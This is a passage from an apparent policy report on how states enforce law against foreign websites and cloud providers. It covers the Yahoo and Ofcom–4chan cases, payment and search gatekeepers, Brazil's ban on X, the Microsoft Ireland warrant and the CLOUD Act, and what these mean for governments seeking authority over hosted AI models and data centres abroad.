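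Gomez was not persuaded that the task was impossible. Yahoo already showed advertisements in French to visitors from France, so he reasoned that either its method of locating visitors worked or it was misleading its advertisers. He also treated the advertisements as proof that Yahoo knew it was addressing people in France, which gave his court a link to the case. He added that, even without geolocation, Yahoo could refuse to let sellers deliver Nazi objects to French addresses. Since the company already banned cigarettes, live animals and human organs from its auctions, he thought banning Nazi objects too would cost it very little.

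On 20 November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply with his order. After that, it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay.

### Why Yahoo gave way

Yahoo did not pursue an appeal in France. In December it sued the two French associations in California, asking for a declaration that no American court could enforce the orders. In early 2001, before the three months were up, it banned auctions of items associated with groups known for hateful and violent positions towards people because of race or similar factors.

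The California judge ruled for Yahoo later that year on First Amendment grounds, and the associations appealed. In *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the dismissal of Yahoo's suit by six votes to five, but the six did not agree on a reason. Three thought that American courts had no power over the French associations. The other three thought the case was premature because nobody knew whether the Paris court would find that Yahoo was still breaking the orders.

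Those last three judges also explained why Yahoo had little to fear in the United States. American courts do not collect fines for foreign governments or courts, regardless of what the First Amendment may require, so the judges considered it "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce the French penalty. The Paris court had not yet imposed the penalty, and neither association had asked it to in the five years since the second order.

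Yahoo always maintained that it had changed its policy for its own reasons. This claim is somewhat credible because it hurt Yahoo's lawsuit. The judges wondered what harm the French orders had done if they had not caused the change. Yahoo's compliance was also incomplete. The California judge found that people could still buy *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era coins and stamps on the site, and that searches still led to pages denying the Holocaust.

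Still, the timing strongly suggests that the orders played a part. Yahoo had a subsidiary with an office in Paris, and no American ruling could protect what it owned in France. The associations told the appeals court that they would seek no penalty as long as Yahoo's conduct did not change, but they refused to give up the right to enforce the judgment in France if it returned to its "old ways". Yahoo most likely gave up a small and embarrassing line of business to protect a larger one. Bad publicity may also have contributed, but the court record does not show how much.

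Gomez had asked Yahoo to block only users in France. Yahoo's new policy applied to everyone, so American collectors also lost access to auctions that were legal in the United States. Johnson and Post had warned about this kind of spillover. Unlike CompuServe, which could not limit its block to one country, Yahoo could have filtered out most of its French users, but it chose a simpler rule for the whole site.

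### Elephants and mice

The American law professor Peter Swire compared companies like Yahoo to elephants. Such companies are large and strong enough to fight a law they dislike, but they cannot hide from it because they have offices, employees and bank accounts in the countries where they do business. He compared small operators to mice because they can close one site and open another abroad, so a government may catch one without much effect on the rest. On this view, national law should work well against large companies but poorly against small operators.

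Since 2025, Britain has been testing whether it can enforce its own law against foreign websites. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces duties on websites that people in Britain use, including foreign ones. Its fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. One target is 4chan, an anonymous message board owned by a Delaware company. The law firm Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* puts 4chan's audience at more than 20 million visitors a month, about 1.4 million of them in the UK.

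Ofcom first fined 4chan £20,000, and the site refused to pay, according to *Ofcom declares sovereign immunity from 4chan lawsuit* (2025), a post on Guido Fawkes, a British political site hostile to the regulator. On 27 August 2025, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that the Act could not be enforced against them, according to the law firm Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). Ofcom claimed sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state and its agencies from lawsuits in another state's courts.

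On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras accepted that claim and dismissed the suit. Curcio (2026) reported in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that Ofcom had by then fined 4chan £520,000 that year over its age checks, its assessment of illegal content and its terms of service.

Ofcom had won the case, but the judge's opinion suggested that it was unlikely to collect the money. Judge Contreras noted that 4chan said it had "no presence, infrastructure, or operations abroad", so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penalties at all, a rule that had already made the French penalty unenforceable in California. Byrne, who is 4chan's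 lawyer, treats the matter as settled. When Ofcom asked again for the £520,000, Byrne replied with an AI-generated hamster, as Scottish Legal News reported in *And finally… spin your wheels*. But the judge's remarks do not bind later courts, and Contreras did not rule on 4chan's constitutional arguments.

Most other companies have not paid either. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports that by 6 October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2 percent of the total. Two weeks later, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee that if foreign courts obstructed it, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover a fine.

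These figures fit Swire's prediction, but they come from a skewed sample. Griffiths says Ofcom deliberately began with smaller services that posed particular risks, the vast majority of which were overseas. He expects bigger companies to pay, and says that Ofcom could otherwise get a judgment in a British court and send bailiffs to seize their UK assets. Nobody has yet tested that with a large fine. Large companies have so far fought inside the British system, whereas 4chan never had to challenge Ofcom's data requests before a British judge. According to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*, the three companies argued that the regulator's requests for data on how they moderate content were too burdensome, and a court ruled against them.

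4chan also doesn't quite fit Swire's description of a mouse, because it has not moved or hidden and its lawyer is publicly known. It can ignore the fines because it has no assets in Britain to seize and American courts are unlikely to help Ofcom. Some of the other companies are closer to Swire's description. Griffiths says they have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals little about them. The location of a company's assets therefore seems to matter more for enforcement than its size or its ability to move.

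An unpaid fine doesn't always mean that the rule has failed. According to a report of Dawes's evidence quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), four of the offending sites had blocked UK visitors and three were running unchanged. A site that blocks Britain no longer exposes most British children to its content, although British adults lose access too. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced a £730,000 fine for a pornography provider and reported that the site had introduced age checks.

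The dispute has now moved to Congress and Parliament. Bills before Congress, including the GRANITE Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders. Ofcom has asked Parliament for stronger powers to obtain court orders that cut a site off from its British income or visitors. It currently cannot seek one merely because a company has not paid.

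### What the target must have in the country

A fine works when the company has money that local officials can seize, and Yahoo had a French business to protect. Staff in the country also give the state leverage, as Somm's case showed, although the people within reach may not be the ones who make the decisions. Customers alone give it less leverage. They matter if the company earns enough from them to care about losing them. About 7 percent of 4chan's visitors are British, according to Katten, and Byrne says the site has already accepted the risk that Britain will block it.

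Geolocation changed what a court could reasonably ask of a foreign website. In 1995, CompuServe had to either block material worldwide or defy the Bavarian authorities. By 2000, a judge could order a website to block material in one country and reject its claim that this was impossible. Gomez did not require perfect compliance. He was largely satisfied with the French subsidiary because it had complied "in large measure", and he relied on a filter that he knew would miss at least one French user in ten.

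The same technique gives a website owner an easy way to withdraw from a country. Four of the sites Ofcom targeted did this and kept their users elsewhere. But an owner can lift a block as easily as she imposed it, which is why Ofcom wants to be able to obtain orders against sites that have already withdrawn. Much as Johnson and Post predicted, users can also get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

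The comparison with Yahoo works best for hosted AI models, because their providers can use geolocation to block a single country and many have foreign offices and revenue to lose. If someone publishes model weights and has no money or staff in the country that objects, that country's government is in the same position as Ofcom with 4chan, except that blocking the website would not affect copies people already have.

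## Reaching foreign websites through banks, search engines and network operators

Ofcom could not collect its fines from 4chan because the site had nothing in Britain to seize. But people in Britain reach 4chan through internet providers that have offices and bank accounts there. When authorities cannot enforce the law against a wrongdoer directly, they often turn to a third party whose service the wrongdoer needs.

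Lawyers call this gatekeeper liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent. The standard examples are the accountants and lawyers of a company that commits fraud. He thought this liability suited serious misconduct that ordinary penalties fail to deter and that gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to prevent. The gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and to prevent it even if the wrongdoer tries to get around them, for example by replacing an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts with one who will.

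### Where to block a web page

Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, applied similar reasoning to the internet. He divided the path of a web page into five stages: the server that holds it, that server's internet provider, the large networks in the middle, the user's provider and the user's computer.

The owner of the server usually bears the clearest legal responsibility but may be anonymous or abroad. The server's internet provider may be abroad too, and an owner whose provider cooperates with the authorities can move to one that doesn't. Prosecuting users means taking them to court one at a time. The user's internet provider, however, is local by nature, and the state can reach its equipment and money. There were also few large providers in the American market in 2000, when ten companies took more than 66 percent of the revenue and many smaller providers resold the service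 of larger ones.

American law had almost never held network operators responsible for what their customers downloaded from elsewhere. In August 2002, thirteen record companies sued five American operators to make them block Listen4ever, a website in China that offered copyrighted music. Nobody knew who ran the site, and its Chinese provider had ignored the record companies' letters. The site seems to have gone offline within days, and the record companies dropped the case.

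Pennsylvania had already passed a law that February requiring internet providers to cut off access to child pornography within five business days of being notified of a page by the state's attorney general, or face criminal penalties. A judge ordered WorldCom, a large network operator, to block five sites. Some went offline at the source, and WorldCom blocked two. It said its equipment could not separate Pennsylvanians from its other customers, so it blocked both sites for all of them.

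The block worked by numerical internet address, which unrelated websites often share. One of the illegal pages was on Terra, a Spanish service that hosted pages for many people, and Terra removed it when WorldCom asked. Zittrain pointed out that Pennsylvanians would otherwise have lost access to the pages of Terra's innocent customers as well.

A federal judge struck down the law in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (DuBois, 2004). The civil liberties groups that brought the case argued that providers had blocked more than 1.5 million innocent websites. The state replied that providers had chosen crude methods when more precise ones were available. The judge rejected this defence. He found "massive suppression" of lawful speech and little evidence that the law had reduced the production of child pornography or the abuse behind it.

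He also found the procedure inadequate. A judge could order a block after hearing only the attorney general's side, and needed only "probable cause" to believe the material was illegal. Nobody had to tell the publisher, the order had no time limit, and when users tried to open the page, the connection failed without explanation.

### From a spam email to a bank in Baku

Blocking hides a website from people in one place. If the site exists to make money, a government or a company it has harmed can also try to cut off its income. The best evidence on where to do that comes from *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of spam by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues.

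One example began on 27 October 2010, when a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a Russian domain name, which a server in China translated into the numerical address of a web server in Brazil. A machine in Turkey served the payment page. The customer's money went to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later in an envelope from Chennai, India. A government that wanted to stop the sale would have had to deal with at least six countries.

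The researchers wanted to know which of these stages the sellers would find hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected almost a billion web links from spam. Their software visited sites whose domain names accounted for 98 percent of the links and grouped pages with similar content. The researchers concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, which they traced to 45 "affiliate programmes". Such a programme supplies the online shop, takes the payment and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent.

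The researchers had to make purchases to identify the merchants' banks. A card payment runs from the customer's bank, through a network such as Visa, to the merchant's bank. The customer never sees the name of the merchant's bank, but it appears in the records of the bank that issued the card. The researchers therefore arranged with a card issuer to see those records and used a new prepaid Visa card for each order. They attempted 120 purchases. The merchant's bank obtained authorisation for 76, and 56 went through to final payment. Of those 56 orders, 49 arrived.

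The table compares three of the stages.

| Stage | Concentration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrars | One Russian company, NauNet, registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains | Under $1 for a new name bought in bulk, with about 900 accredited registrars to choose from |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company, Evolva, hosted just over 10 percent of the web servers | A new server on demand, from about $30 a month with a host that ignores complaints |
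| Merchant banks | Three banks handled payment for over 95 percent of the goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus set-up fees and money held back as security |

The 76 authorised purchases went through only 13 banks. To calculate the 95 percent figure, the researchers weighted each programme by the amount of spam advertising it and assumed that it used the same bank for all its sites. They found only two exceptions among their purchases. But because the figure measures advertising rather than sales, it would give too much weight to a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little.

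A seller who lost a domain name at NauNet could buy another almost at once, so NauNet's share of the domains is less of a weak point than it seems. Banks are harder to replace, because very few would knowingly take such customers. The researchers kept buying for another four months and found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to them.

A bank in Baku needed Visa to reach Western customers. According to Krebs on Security (2012), Visa's and MasterCard's contracts with banks prohibit sales that are illegal in the buyer's country. The contracts therefore extended American legal restrictions to the bank, even though no American official could order it to close an account and the sales may not have been illegal in Azerbaijan. After a complaint, the card network warns the merchant's bank, which must investigate and then either contest the complaint or stop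 the sales. If it does neither, it faces escalating fines.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and companies whose brands the sellers were using began to complain in large numbers. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the results by combining 429 successful purchases from 40 programmes, made over two years, with records of about 170 complaints.

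The accounts named in complaints usually disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked where the programme's next payment went.

| After an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Next payment went through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Next payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

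Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another, but the figures show much less difference in how often a programme stopped taking payments altogether. Moving was still expensive, because banks commonly withhold 10 percent of a risky merchant's income for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

Sellers of pirated software fared much worse than sellers of medicines. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products and every new account those programmes opened. Of the software accounts named in complaints, 38 percent closed and had no further successful purchase afterwards, compared with 13 percent for pharmacies. Complaints named only 16 software accounts, but sellers' messages support this finding. "All OEM affiliate programs have closed," one wrote on a Russian-language forum,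 using the trade's name for pirated software. Some sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin instead, reportedly without success.

The pharmacies had more money and faced less systematic pressure, and they adapted. Some told banks that they were selling cosmetics or groceries. Others replaced Viagra with its unbranded equivalent, which gave the brand's owner less reason to complain. Many tried to detect test purchases by phoning new customers or asking for a scan of a driving licence. These checks also drove away real buyers, and one spammer reported that only about 10 percent of his orders now went through. According to McCoy (2016), rogue payment companies were by then sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

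Complaints about single accounts therefore mostly raised the sellers' costs. To put a programme out of business, the software company had to keep complaining until no bank wanted that programme as a customer.

### Two courts and one search engine

A website also loses sales when customers cannot find it, so courts have ordered search engines to remove results. Google is an attractive target for these orders because it handles most of the world's searches and does business in many countries. For each order, it must decide whether to remove the result in one country or in all of them.

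Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, made devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. It accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and kept selling over the internet from an unknown location. Google agreed to remove 345 Datalink pages from google.ca's search results, but Datalink moved its material to new pages. Datalink sold mostly to buyers outside Canada, who could still find all of its pages through other versions of Google.

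A court in British Columbia then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two in *Google v. Equustek*. Justice Rosalie Abella reasoned that Datalink depended on Google to reach its customers, and that an order limited to Canada would not prevent the harm. If the order required Google to break another country's law, Google could ask for the order to be changed. The two dissenting judges objected that Google had done nothing wrong and that people could still find Datalink in other ways.

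Google went to a federal court in California, which ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States because an American statute protects internet companies from liability for other people's content. Equustek did not defend the case. Google took the ruling back to British Columbia, where a judge refused in 2018 to lift the order. American law did not require Google to display Datalink's websites, so the company could obey the order without breaking American law.

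In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the European Union's Court of Justice considered a different kind of removal. Under EU law, people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results of searches for their name. CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to do this on all its sites worldwide. The Court held that EU law requires search engines to remove the links only from their versions for EU countries, but also to prevent or seriously discourage users in the EU from finding them on other versions. Google could do the latter with geolocation, which the experts had assessed in the Yahoo case.

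The Court's main reason was that countries strike very different balances between privacy and the public's right to information. This mattered less in Equustek, since few countries would defend a right to sell goods made with stolen trade secrets. The European ruling did not prohibit worldwide removal, and a national authority may still order it after weighing the two rights. The two courts therefore disagreed less than it appears from the results.

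### Brazil's ban on X

Both courts asked Google to act against somebody else. In 2024 Brazil used gatekeepers against a company about as prominent as Google, Elon Musk's social network X. Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, and on 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazil could then no longer put pressure on a local representative, as Bavaria had done with CompuServe's manager.

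On 30 August, after X missed a deadline to name a new representative, Moraes suspended the network throughout Brazil. The telecoms regulator, Anatel, passed the order to the country's thousands of internet providers, including Starlink, the satellite service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Starlink's satellites don't need Brazilian cables, but the company had customers, a licence and bank accounts in Brazil. Moraes had frozen the accounts the day before to secure X's unpaid fines, on the ground that X and Starlink belonged to one economic group. Starlink at first told Anatel that it would not block X until the court released its money, but it gave in on 3 September.

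Ten days later Moraes transferred about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) from X's and Starlink's accounts to the government and lifted the freeze. More than half of the money was Starlink's. Taking Starlink's money was the most disputed part of the affair, because SpaceX had other shareholders and Starlink had not been a party to X's quarrel with the court.

Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. VPN companies reported a surge in demand from Brazil, but that is a poor measure of how many people evaded the ban, because some subscribers wanted a VPN for other purposes and a VPN hides its user's location.

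The block failed much more widely on 18 September, when many Brazilians could use X again without a VPN. X had begun sending its traffic through Cloudflare, an American firm that delivers web pages for many sites. Providers could no longer block X's addresses without cutting off unrelated services that shared them, much as WorldCom could not have blocked one page on Terra. X said the return of service was inadvertent. Moraes imposed a new daily fine of 5 million reais, and Cloudflare separated X's traffic from the rest so that providers could block it again.

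X then blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid its fines, which came to 28.6 million reais. Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October. The frozen bank accounts cannot fully explain why X changed its mind, because the court had released them before X complied. The ban was still cutting X off from more than 20 million people, one of its largest national audiences, and a rival network, Bluesky, had gained over two million users within days. X said afterwards that restoring access for Brazilians had been paramount. Seizing Starlink's money mattered mainly because it made a reluctant provider comply with the ban and covered part of the fines.

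### Which gatekeepers to use, and who else they hurt

A good chokepoint is a stage that many users depend on, that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace. The spam study shows why the last condition matters. NauNet had almost 40 percent of the domains but little power over sellers, because they could go elsewhere. Brazil, by contrast, had thousands of internet providers, but their number mattered less because users could not easily find one outside Anatel's authority. VPNs weakened the ban by giving users a substitute.

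The harm to other people depends largely on how precisely a gatekeeper can act. A bank can close one merchant's account, and Google can remove one website from its search results, without affecting others. An internet provider that blocks an IP address may affect a million bystanders, and Brazil blocked X for every user in a dispute over a limited number of accounts. Better equipment can reduce this problem, but Zittrain warned that it also makes censorship easier. Tools that providers develop to block child pornography would work equally well for a government that wanted to block its critics.

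Critics also object that gatekeepers punish people without a fair hearing. A bank that faces rising fines for keeping a merchant, and earns only a small fee from it, has good reason to drop the merchant even when the complaint is doubtful. Pressure can also work without legal backing. In 2013 MasterCard ended its relationship with an anti-Semitic website after advocacy groups complained, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Credit Cards Under Pressure To Police Online Expression* (2013). That same year the big card companies announced they would stop processing payments for sites that published police mug shots and charged people to remove them. Companies can use the same power against more defensible businesses. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) considers such private enforcement promising for regulators with few resources, but warns that bad design would create "unaccountable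 authority".

Legislators can improve some of this by changing the procedure. Zittrain suggested that they require an attempt to notify the publisher, a chance to object, regular review of each block and a public list of blocks showing who ordered each one. He worried most about informal requests, which leave nothing for a court to review. Each safeguard takes time, however, and the complaints against software pirates worked partly because accounts closed faster than sellers could open new ones.

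Like other online businesses, a foreign company that sells access to a hosted AI model needs intermediaries such as card networks, internet providers and, for its mobile apps, Apple's and Google's app stores. Someone who gives away model weights has no payments to cut off, so a government could only order internet providers to block the download page or search engines to remove it from their results.

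## Microsoft's server in Ireland: where the data is, or who controls it

Brazil could make Starlink block X because Starlink had money and a licence in Brazil. A government can also use a company within its reach to get something stored abroad. In 2013, American prosecutors wanted emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. They could have asked the Irish government for help, but instead they served a warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State. The dispute lasted more than four years, until Congress passed a law that covers American cloud companies wherever their servers are.

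### A warrant for emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013, James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, found probable cause to believe that someone was using an MSN email account for drug trafficking. He issued a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that governs when the government can obtain emails from the company that stores them. Microsoft handed over the account records it held in the United States but refused to hand over the emails.

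According to the Second Circuit's decision in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the emails were in Dublin because Microsoft stored each account near the place its user gave as home, partly to make the service faster. It did not check the user's answer. After moving an account to Dublin, Microsoft deleted the emails from its American servers, but staff in the United States could still retrieve them with a database program.

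Microsoft argued that the order was a warrant, and that American officers can normally use a search warrant only on American territory. The prosecutors replied that this warrant worked like a subpoena, an order to produce documents, because no officer would enter the Dublin building. A company that receives a subpoena must produce the documents it controls, even if they are abroad. Francis agreed with the prosecutors, and so did the district court in 2014. Microsoft and the government then arranged for the court to hold the company in contempt so that it could appeal.

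American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and both sides accepted that the 1986 act had no force abroad. They disagreed about whether the government was applying it abroad. The government argued that it was not, because Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States. On 14 July 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney reasoned that Congress had passed the act mainly to protect privacy, and that Microsoft would invade its customer's privacy in Dublin, where it would collect the emails on the government's behalf. She found that the subpoena cases did not apply because they concerned companies' own records, whereas Microsoft was storing a customer's emails.

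Judge Lynch, one of her two colleagues, agreed with the result but disliked its consequences. He pointed out that if the emails had been on a server in Redmond, the same evidence would have allowed agents to force their way into Microsoft's headquarters and seize the machine (Lynch, 2016). The customer's protection therefore depended on a business decision that Microsoft could reverse whenever it chose. He urged Congress to rewrite the law.

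The government asked the full court to rehear the case, but in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) the Second Circuit's eligible judges split four to four, which left the ruling in place. Carney defended the ruling with a hypothetical in which an Irish company with a branch in New York holds an Irish citizen's emails in Ireland, and handing them over would break Irish law. If only the place of disclosure counted, an American warrant served on the branch would be a purely domestic matter. She found it hard to believe that Congress had intended this in 1986.

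### Google's moving files

Carney ruled on the assumption that emails are stored in a particular place, but Google's often were not. Its network could split one file into pieces, keep the pieces in different countries and move them automatically to improve performance. A file could move after a prosecutor applied for a warrant and before Google received it, and for some services Google could not tell where the data was.

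After the Microsoft ruling, Google began to hand over only data it could confirm was stored in the United States. Rueter (2017) was the first judge to reject this practice, in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google*. The case concerned two investigations in which the suspects lived in the United States and the alleged crimes had happened there. Judge Rueter held that copying a file to California took nothing away from its owner, since Google moved customers' files all the time without telling them, and that the invasion of privacy would occur when an FBI agent read the emails in Pennsylvania.

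The usual alternative to a warrant is a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. The process is slow even when the data's location is known, and many countries have no such treaty with the United States. For Google's data, prosecutors also did not know which government to ask. The only employees who could retrieve the data for the authorities worked in the United States.

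By September 2017, eleven judges in five other circuits had rejected the Second Circuit's view, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* (2017). They all sat in lower courts and could not overrule it. Google agreed to obey new warrants outside the Second Circuit, but Microsoft kept refusing nationwide. Whether investigators could get a suspect's foreign-stored emails therefore depended on which company the suspect used and which court issued the warrant.

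### The CLOUD Act

The Supreme Court took the case but never decided the question. On 23 March 2018, the U.S. Congress passed the *CLOUD Act* (2018), short for Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data. The act requires providers to preserve or disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) told the Supreme Court that Microsoft's only objection no longer applied. On 17 April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) declared the case moot and vacated the Second Circuit's judgment.

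Congress had applied the rule for subpoenas to emails. A 1983 decision that Rueter quotes states that rule: "The test for production of documents is control, not location." In the terms used for AI systems, the act replaced a location-based lever with a person-based one. The company does not have to be American. The act mentions foreign providers, and Carney had observed that the government's reasoning would cover any foreign company with a sufficient presence in the United States.

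The U.S. Department of Justice maintained in a later white paper, *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*, that the act "simply clarified" existing law. That fairly describes the law as Rueter and ten other judges had read it, but the act reversed the Second Circuit's reading. The department had a stronger argument in 2017, when it said that other governments already claimed the power to demand data stored abroad, and listed Australia, Brazil, France, the United Kingdom and Ireland itself among them.

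### When obeying one country breaks the law of another

A foreign law may forbid a provider to comply with an American warrant. The act gives the provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change the warrant. To do so, the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "US person" (a citizen, permanent resident or American company, for example) and does not live in the United States. It must also reasonably believe that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government.

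The court can then help only if disclosure would break that law and the interests of justice favour the provider. The judge weighs the American investigators' needs against the foreign government's interest in secrecy. The judge also considers the penalties the provider faces, the customer's connection with the United States and whether investigators could get the evidence another way. While the court decides, the provider normally has to keep the data but need not hand it over.

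To qualify, a government must give providers similar rights to object and have an executive agreement with the United States. The US attorney general must certify that the country's law protects privacy and civil liberties, including fair trials and free expression. In return, its police can send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases. Each order must name a specific person, account or device and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. The foreign government may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. Congress did not require the United States to make a matching promise, although an agreement could include one.

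The special procedure is unavailable for every other country. In those cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*, courts fall back on comity, the older and looser practice of respecting other states' laws and interests. A provider can still argue that the warrant would make it break Chinese law, for example, but it has no statutory list of factors to cite.

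Under Article 48 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, a foreign court or agency's order that a company hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The article leaves room for "other grounds for transfer", but Microsoft and the U.S. Department of Justice disagreed about how much. Microsoft argued that the GDPR would prohibit it from complying with warrants like the one for Dublin. The department answered that companies could rely on exceptions elsewhere in the regulation, such as the one for transfers needed for important reasons of public interest.

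The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published its final interpretation of Article 48 in *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). Before a company in the EU sends data in response to a foreign order, it needs both a legal basis for handling the data in this way and one of the GDPR's permitted grounds for sending data abroad. The order alone provides neither. If a legal assistance treaty exists, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the company's own government.

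One paragraph of the guidelines describes a situation close to the Microsoft case. If American officials order a parent company in the United States to produce data, and the parent asks its European subsidiary for it, Article 48 does not apply, because nobody has sent a foreign order to a company in Europe. The subsidiary's transfer to its parent must still satisfy the rest of the regulation. Article 48 therefore does not cover the route that American prosecutors are most likely to use, even though it looks like Europe's direct answer to the CLOUD Act. The protection comes from the general rules on transfers instead.

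American and European authorities can both enforce their rules against a company like Microsoft, which has staff and money in both places. An American judge can hold the parent company in contempt, and a European regulator can act against the subsidiary in Dublin. It is less clear how often companies face a real conflict between the two sets of rules. The Justice Department stated in 2017 that it knew of no case in which a provider had reported such a conflict, and Microsoft never claimed that producing the Dublin emails would break Irish law. But the department was a party to the dispute, and it was writing before the GDPR applied.

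### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

The CLOUD Act covers stored data, but its principle could also apply to AI hardware. If an American company runs a data centre in another country, the United States has a basis for claiming jurisdiction there without owning the land or the chips. How much this matters depends on how many foreign data centres American companies run.

The fullest attempt at a count is by Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres or supercomputers. They read the news reports, government announcements and industry pages that turned up, and recorded 26 details of each project by hand or with a script whose output they checked. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123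 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including within China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
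| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but their projects were the large ones. If we count only investment with a known American or Chinese operator, American companies ran all of it in 26 countries and Chinese companies ran all of it in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. Only five countries had both.

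The table's biggest weakness is its last row. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects, which account for 36 percent of the investment, perhaps often because the data centre was still being planned. American companies' share of the investment is 48 percent if they run none of these projects and 84 percent if they run all of them. For AI projects, the range is 56 to 81 percent. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is about 75 percent.

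Money is also an imperfect measure of compute because construction wages differ between countries and a company that buys chips in bulk pays less for each one. The list leaves out unannounced projects, which probably affects China most. Asking about "sovereign" projects may have favored government schemes over ordinary commercial buildings. The data stops in the third quarter of 2024, before more than two years of very heavy construction.

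Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's compute is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 gives 76 percent of global compute over which the US government might claim authority, or 80 percent using the figure for AI. These totals are rougher than they look, because the 54 percent comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, whereas the 775 projects include small ones and some that may never be built. The study also puts foreign operators' share of investment at about 53 percent, but that seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49 percent. The general finding still holds, because even the lowest estimate gives American companies nearly half the investment.

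### Building at home or changing the operator

Many governments have tried to reduce their dependence on other countries by having data centres built on their own territory. India's data centre policy treats domestic hosting as a matter of national interest, and the European Commission's plan for AI treats domestic data centres and clouds as essential to European sovereignty. But under a rule based on control, hosting data locally does not by itself keep it out of a foreign government's reach. After March 2018, the server's location in Dublin would not have protected the Microsoft customer's data from a US warrant.

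A "sovereign cloud" is meant to solve this by changing who manages the service as well as where it is. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that customers outside the United States can put data beyond the exclusive reach of American law by changing how their cloud is managed. If a French company runs the service and holds the only administrator accounts, while an American company merely supplies the software, the American company could respond to a warrant by saying that it has no control over the data. A judge might still ask whether it had kept some practical means of access, such as remote maintenance. If the American company can retrieve the files from its own offices, as Microsoft could in 2013, calling the service "sovereign" in the contract does little to protect them from a warrant.

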